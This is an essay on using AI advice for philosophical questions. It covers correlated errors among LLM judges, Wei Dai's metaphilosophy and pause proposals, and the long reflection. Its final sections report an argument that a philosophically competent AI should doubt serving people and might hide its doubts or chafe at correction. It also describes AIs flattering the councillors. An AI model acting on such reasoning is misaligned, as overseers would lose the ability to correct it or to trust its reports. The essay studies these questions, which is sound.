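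The settled questions are also unusual, because a proof or an experiment often settled them. Moral questions raise another difficulty, because if researchers score answers about values by what people believe today, they will reward constitutions that share our mistakes. When asked for a philosophical dispute that AI might resolve, Shulman avoided current ones, which he said would offend people, and mentioned the divine right of kings. He added that arguments for keeping women out of professions relied on false claims about harm to society, which better evidence could correct.

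A bad result would be more informative than a good one. If a constitution led a model to defend the divine right of kings after reading the best arguments against it, the council would have a good reason not to use that constitution.

### When agreement among AIs counts as evidence

If several constitutions have equally good records, the council could look for answers that their AIs agree on. Shulman expects agreement to be persuasive when rivals build the AIs. Scientists of many religions accept the same dates for the dinosaurs, although their religions' creation stories conflict. Similarly, political opponents could each train an AI to predict the world accurately and see whether the AIs give the same answers.

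Agreement among AIs is the strongest evidence for an answer when they would probably have disagreed if it were false. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) explains that combining different models improves accuracy only to the extent that their errors are independent. With independent errors, the models' wrong answers differ from each other, so the correct answer gets the most votes.

But even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it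 overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

Part of this overlap may be due to the questions, since some wrong options tempt everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 models and allowed for this by using the other models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. Pairs of models still shared more errors than expected, but the excess was about half as large for pairs whose writing differed most in structure. They measured this difference by how much a compression program could shrink the two models' texts together. The association was modest, but a council choosing advisers might learn more from how differently they write than from which companies made them.

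Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a group of AI judges is equivalent to. A group of *n* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ* is equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. The AIs in their study chose the better of two answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured errors in forecasting, and the last row of the table applies the formula to its results.

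| Group | AI judges | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each prompted in two ways | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, forecasting | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

If further models had the same 0.56 correlation, adding them would never make the group worth more than about 1.8 independent judges. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, though on different questions. Accuracy is a separate matter from independence, however. A majority of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93.3% of the time on one set of answers, compared with 91.5% for the mixed group of eleven.

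A majority vote among models is sometimes less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but nobody could tell which one without an answer key.

The AIs might also agree because they all want to please the council. If the councillors' question reveals that they hope to deny the programs rights, ten flattering AIs will all find reasons to do so. The council could test for this by asking fresh copies the same question, worded to suggest the opposite hope. If the answers reverse, the first agreement was no evidence that the programs lack rights. Hossain and colleagues tested whether training on preferences explains why AI judges share errors. In small models,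 the correlation between judges' errors fell slightly after such training, from 0.17 to 0.15, so this training alone probably doesn't explain the overlap. But their experiment measured errors in comparing answers, not flattery.

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) surveyed eight models from six companies on 119 positions about subjects such as human nature, knowledge and the purpose of life. The models agreed on about half of the positions, including that the highest state of consciousness transcends the ego, but disagreed about whether morality has a transcendent source. Lopez-Sola and colleagues warn that the models' answers are not independent, because the models share training data and methods.

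These views also changed easily. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness and care for others shifted the models' answers on more than half of the positions. Later training may influence them too. One version of Meta's Llama rated the world about as good and safe as people do before that training, while the version trained from it rated the world significantly lower. This is only one pair of models, but if companies use similar training methods, their AIs could end up sharing an outlook that none of them reached by reasoning.

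If the AIs had different epistemic constitutions, the council could learn more from a disagreement, because it could ask which rule led them to different answers and then examine that rule. Errors that come from shared texts would remain, such as an assumption that only living things can suffer.

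## Wei Dai's proposals to understand philosophy first or to protect human deliberation

Shulman's plan, like most of the others, would have AIs do philosophy before anyone understands what makes philosophical reasoning correct. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his early work on cryptocurrency, thinks this is very dangerous. He wants people to answer that question first, which is the task of metaphilosophy. Because that could take decades, he also wants to protect the human discussions that produce philosophy now, and to stop or slow AI development to give them time.

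### Three ways to handle unsolved problems

In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013), Dai asks how the builders of a very powerful AI could deal with philosophical problems that nobody has solved. The AI would have to know which futures are valuable. That is a question for moral philosophy, which depends in turn on the philosophy of mind and several other subjects. He sees three options:

- **Normative AI.** The builders solve the problems themselves and program in the answers.
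- **Black-box metaphilosophical AI.** The AI uses the minds of human philosophers to get answers, and nobody needs to understand how those philosophers reach them.
- **White-box metaphilosophical AI.** The builders understand philosophical reasoning well enough to write it down as an algorithm.

A council that used a normative AI would rely on whatever the AI's builders had decided about digital minds. A black-box AI would give the council a prediction of what certain philosophers would conclude. Only a white-box AI would follow an explicit method that someone could inspect.

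Dai objects to all three. The builders of a normative AI would have to anticipate every philosophical problem it might face. They can foresee some, such as those that arise when a mind can be copied, but they don't know which others they have missed.

People can't easily test a black box because they don't understand it. Dai's example is Christiano's early proposal, in which the AI's goal is whatever a simulated person eventually decides on. The AI would need superhuman power before it could run the simulation, so nobody could safely test it beforehand, and it might cause a disaster before it had any answers. A commenter replied that an AI can protect the definition of its goal without yet knowing what the goal is, and that people could test the simulated philosophers separately once they knew how to copy a brain into software. Dai answered that AIs loosely modelled on the brain would probably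 arrive before accurate copies, so a plan that waited for accurate copies would come too late.

Wei Dai considered the white-box route perhaps the most promising, mainly because so few people had tried it that there was no strong evidence against it. But he saw no progress on it. He concluded that people probably couldn't solve these problems with high confidence until they became considerably smarter, and suggested raising human intelligence first, for example through embryo selection.

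### A slow method with no signal that it has finished

Dai gave a fuller account of philosophy in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). He starts from the idea that philosophy is what people do with confusing questions, which they have no established method for answering. AI systems often answer confidently in situations unlike their training, whereas people sometimes notice that a situation is unfamiliar and feel confused. For example, a person who is asked whether insects have moral status may realise that their usual rules don't cover the case, and start to reason about the rules.

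A commenter thought a machine could do something similar. If a coin lands heads 1,000 times and then tails once, a program that follows probability theory becomes less certain about how the coin behaves, and can respond by exploring more. This would help the program detect that something was wrong, but not work out how to reason about a new moral question.

Dai thinks philosophy may also be completely general, since we have no reason to think that any kind of problem is beyond it. But it is very slow. One person can spend a lifetime on a problem without earning much confidence in an answer, and humanity has worked on some problems for thousands of years. Philosophy is therefore best used to find faster methods. People used it to develop the scientific method and formal logic, then used those to answer individual questions. Dai hopes that people can also use philosophy to find a faster way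 to answer philosophical questions.

He compares philosophy to a debate with no fixed last round. Mathematicians can settle a dispute with a proof, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and fixing mistakes. In the theory of AI debate, each extra round lets a judge settle harder questions, so if philosophy can handle problems of every kind, no fixed number of rounds may be enough for all of them. Another commenter explains that each step in a mathematical proof follows an agreed rule, while a step in a philosophical argument can be refuted by an objection nobody has thought of yet, which can be refuted in turn.

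Dai's third comparison is with a machine, described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can change its earlier output. Suppose you ask such a machine whether a certain program will ever stop running. It writes "no", starts the program, and changes its answer to "yes" if the program stops. Its final answer is always right, but as long as the answer is "no", you can't tell whether it is final. No ordinary program can answer this question correctly in every case and also indicate when its answer is final.

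Philosophers likewise keep changing their minds as new arguments arrive, and never know whether their current answer is final. Long agreement doesn't reliably show that it is. One reader points out that philosophers accepted the theory of knowledge as justified true belief for some 2,300 years before Gettier published his counterexamples. If Dai is right, the council could already have the correct answer about digital minds and have no way to know it.

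Schmidhuber's machine solves a problem only if it eventually reaches the correct answer and stops changing it. Nobody has shown that human philosophers would do this, however long they had, so the comparison is generous to philosophy in this respect. A sceptical commenter thinks philosophers are good at asking questions and breaking them into parts that a science can answer, but terrible at finding answers themselves.

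### Copying the judgement without the rest

The obvious way to build a black box today is to train an AI on what philosophers write and say. To show what this might leave out, Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts:

1. People propose new ideas, arguments and objections.
2. They evaluate the ones they have.
3. What they have considered so far changes their state of mind, which changes how they do the first two.

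Suppose a philosopher called Maria spends a year grading arguments about digital minds. She gives 500 grades and has two new ideas of her own. In June she reads about the case of a person who has lost all feeling and is killed against their will. Afterwards she puts a little less trust in arguments that tie moral wrongs to feelings. She never writes this down, but it changes how she grades and which questions she asks.

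Developers have 500 examples of Maria's evaluations, so they can train an AI to imitate them. They could then search for the arguments that this AI rates highest. Dai admits that this might work out well, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that it would without understanding philosophy better. The first and third parts are harder to learn, because two new ideas a year give the developers very little data and nobody can observe the change in Maria's mind.

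Language models have weakened this objection since 2019. They learn from whole books and articles, which contain new ideas as well as verdicts, and the earlier text in a conversation changes the ideas they generate later. But philosophers rarely publish explanations of why an argument gradually stopped convincing them, so the third part is still mostly missing from the training data.

### Objections to studying metaphilosophy

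When Dai asked in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) why almost nobody else worked on the subject, one commenter called it "hopelessly broad". The commenter argued that anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem ends up at metaphilosophy, and that a category containing everything is a sign of confusion. The commenter also argued that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. They expected to learn more philosophy from building a company than from thinking hard in isolation, and compared this to physicists building particle accelerators to test their theories.

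Dai asked which philosophical questions building a company would clarify, and whether anyone had ever succeeded that way. The commenter said that it had clarified their values and improved their practical decisions. That is plausible, but the councillors would not learn from running a company whether a program can suffer. Dai has since drawn a narrower distinction, between philosophers, who work directly on confusing problems with methods they poorly understand, and metaphilosophers, who study those methods. A metaphilosopher might ask, for instance, what all the problems we call philosophical have in common.

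The same commenter suspected that there may be no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences. Dai agreed that this is possible and wished more people would study it. Another reader thought that the lack of a right way would make the work more urgent. If nothing outside us determines the right method, a smarter AI can't discover it for us, and people should decide which methods they endorse before they delegate to AI.

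Someone else thinks Dai overestimates the difficulty because he mistakes indecision for uncertainty. You can be uncertain about a question that has an answer, but you may also be undecided between two incompatible ways of thinking, and then no research will tell you which to choose. If the council's question is like that, the councillors need to choose a way of thinking rather than wait for a discovery. But they would first have to know whether it is, and philosophers disagree about that too.

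Understanding philosophy in general may also be no easier than solving particular philosophical problems. One commenter on Dai's 2019 post imagined someone who can't understand mathematics and so offers to work on meta-mathematics instead. Another noted that people could walk long before they could program a robot to walk, and expected a solution to metaphilosophy only after philosophers had solved many ordinary problems and noticed what the solutions share. Dai replied that people can already do philosophy, only slowly, so the comparison with robots is inconclusive. He also gave a case in which the general problem is easier. An AI programmed with a good decision theory could solve a complicated decision problem that its programmers hardly understood.

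Wei Dai never expected anyone to finish this work before very capable AI arrives. He called it a small chance of a high return, and thought that even failed attempts would help show that the problem is hard. Without that evidence, he didn't know how to persuade people to accept a sacrifice as large as stopping technological progress.

### Taking only the next steps

Carlsmith would leave some delicate questions until safe AIs can help answer them. On this view, people have to take the next steps well, but they don't need to know all the later ones. This seems right for many questions. For example, the council doesn't need a theory of value for the distant future in order to have the company store programs instead of deleting them.

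Dai argues, however, that designing an AI can already commit its builders to a view about the nature of morality. If objective moral truths exist, builders should make an AI that can discover and follow them, and aligning it with human values would be pointless, but if no such truths exist, an AI built this way would be disastrous. Similarly, people may badly need an AI's help to think about their own values if they can be mistaken about them, but they don't need that help if they can't be mistaken. Dai suspects that many researchers make such assumptions without noticing. Carlsmith's approach is safest where a step leaves several of these possibilities open.

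A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* proposed a more practical route. Researchers would build various models of philosophical reasoning and keep improving them. They would compare the models with one another, with examples of human reasoning not used to build them, and with groups of people reasoning under protection. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could take actions that most of the models rated as acceptable and not disastrous, which is a much weaker requirement than agreement on the right answer.

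Dai replied that researchers could easily miss errors they hadn't known to test for, because the models could fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody had yet recognised. Suppose the models pass all 1,000 tests that researchers drew at random from the problems they know about. The researchers can be about 95% confident that the failure rate on such problems is below 0.3%, but they will have learned nothing about other kinds of problem. Researchers in 1900, for example, would hardly have thought to ask whether a thousand running copies of one program count as a thousand beings or as one. Dai considered the proposal much riskier than either understanding philosophy or protecting the people who do it, though he granted that it could lead to a good outcome.

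### The long reflection

Dai thinks of human philosophy as a machine that can solve important problems. If you had only one such machine, and could neither copy it nor work out how it operated, you would put layers of protection around it. In 2019 he imagined a group of the best AI researchers, philosophers and others in a safe environment, with good rules for dealing with one another. They could hand work over to other ways of reasoning, including AI, but nothing would hurry them into it. He didn't have the details but thought they would not be hugely difficult to work out.

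The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed something similar for humanity as a whole, which they call the long reflection. People would first make themselves safe from extinction and similar catastrophes, then take as long as they needed to work out what is valuable. They would put off anything irreversible until they had done so. MacAskill still rejects aiming straight for one vision of the best future. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that locking in today's best guesses could make our undetected errors permanent.

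One difficulty is deciding who takes part. A small group of experts could think carefully, but its members might share blind spots, and the rest of humanity might not accept its conclusions. Including everyone would avoid the charge that a few people had decided for all, but Dai writes in recent forum comments that the vast majority of people seem to lack both the raw ability and a reasonable philosophical tradition for reflecting well on their values. He adds that people take moral positions partly to gain status, and that discussions usually leave this out because admitting it lowers their status. People also disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so it is hard to write rules that help the better ones win. Dai thinks writing such rules would take a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone accepts it. If so, the long reflection can't simply replace work on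 metaphilosophy.

Someone would also have to stop rivals from racing ahead with AI or settling other star systems while people deliberate. That guard would need power over everyone, and could use it to influence the deliberation or end it early. In the discussion of Dai's 2013 post, one participant wanted an AI that would improve life on Earth and leave the rest of the universe for people to decide about later. Dai asked how it could prevent horrors such as privately run simulations full of suffering. The participant answered that it would need power only over people, not over the whole universe. That is still a lot of power to give an AI whose builders haven't worked out what it should value.

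Without AI advice, the reflection may be too slow to survive politically, but participants who use it face the council's problem again. Dai describes philosophical argument as a tree of arguments, objections and replies that grows exponentially, and nobody knows how much of it people must explore before they can settle a question. If every argument attracts three replies, the tree has 88,573 entries after ten rounds of replies and more than five billion after twenty. AIs could write far more of it than any human could read. They would also choose which branches to pursue, which takes judgement they may not have. Dai expects many people to be tempted to let the AIs draw the conclusions as well.

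The participants wouldn't know when to stop, either. If philosophy works like Schmidhuber's machine, a century without new objections doesn't prove that the question is settled, and they would eventually have to act anyway.

### Buying time

Dai says he was the first to argue for pausing AI development because making AI safe is so technically difficult. He made this argument in 2004 and again in 2011. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a running thread of his notes, he says a pause probably needs to last several decades. One reason he gives is that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy. He estimates that solving it would take at least multiple decades, based on philosophers' slow progress in understanding the nature of morality and mathematics.

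He also fears that AI will speed up science, technology and the manipulation of people much more than philosophy, because philosophy lacks the huge amounts of data and the fast, easily obtained feedback that developers use to train AI. AIs could even set philosophy back if they become better at inventing plausible ideas and defending people's bad ones than at making real progress. But he notes that philosophers mostly don't have to wait for experiments as scientists do, so a competent AI might accelerate philosophy more than science. He says he isn't sure what follows from that.

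Some people would rather pause later, when AIs can help solve the problem. One of them suggests that a later pause could plausibly do ten times as much good as an early one. Dai asks why there should be only one pause. He argues that an early pause would set a precedent and leave time to make AIs better at philosophy, so they would be more useful during the next one. He concedes that if there is only enough political will for a single short pause, it is unclear when to use it.

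Replies in the thread were often pessimistic. One commenter has believed since the early 1990s that a usefully long pause will never happen, and now expects people to go ahead without a real solution to anything. Another notes that people have worked on some of these problems for centuries, so a few more decades may not be enough. Even if both are right, a short pause would still have some value because it would delay the point at which very persuasive AIs start to influence the debate, though it would hardly give philosophers time to finish.

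Dai was asked what he would do if there were no pause in AI development and he had a billion dollars to spend on AI work. He said he would first want good strategic advice. He has come to think people are terrible at strategy as well as philosophy. He might ask an AI what he should ask it, but he would then have to decide how much to trust its answer.

Another forum member would hand philosophy over to AIs anyway, because they think today's Claude already reasons about it better than the general public or the people in charge. Dai wondered whether different AIs would give different people very different answers, in which case each leader could consult an AI that agreed with them.

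### Whether an obedient AI can be a good philosopher

Dai (2025), in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, still lists metaphilosophy among the problems he has tried to make others see, along with faults in particular ideas such as amplification. One of his main hopes, apart from a pause, has been an AI that is both aligned with people and very good at philosophy. More recently he has argued that training for the first may damage the second:

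1. Nobody has settled the nature of values, so a competent philosopher should be uncertain about it.
2. On some of the live theories, an AI should not simply serve human wishes. There may be moral truths that people get wrong, or the AI may have values of its own that it would discover by reflecting.
3. A competent AI should therefore doubt whether serving people is always right.
4. Training that rewards firm loyalty to people discourages this doubt, along with the reasoning that leads to it.

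He thinks the AI might become convinced that there are no moral truths, since that view fits most easily with being sure of its loyalty. It might also profess uncertainty but never apply it to its own values, or keep its doubts and hide them. He sees a similar conflict in training an AI to accept correction from people who are worse at philosophy than it is. He thought of the argument only recently and doesn't know how much weight to give it. Adelstein and Moorhouse discussed a related worry on Forethought's podcast, that selecting against moral conclusions people find weird could lock in mediocre values.

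The training that makes an AI safe for the council to consult could also bias its answer. An AI that has learned to avoid asking whether it has interests of its own may also avoid asking whether the company's programs have them, or may answer too quickly.

One reply is to divide the work among several AIs. One system could research philosophy without any sense of itself as an agent, another could use the results to plan on behalf of people, and a third could follow instructions. The research system would have no loyalties that its conclusions could conflict with. The person who suggested this was not sure that the conflict would disappear. Nobody has tested whether an AI can reason well about minds and interests without being trained on any view of its own. The council would also still have to judge what the research system wrote.

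In a June 2026 interview, Dai and Forethought discussed whether a good future requires philosophical agreement or only well-designed institutions. A council might let a later vote overturn its decision and give dissenters a formal right to reopen it. These rules would help the council correct a mistake about stored programs, as long as somebody eventually noticed it.
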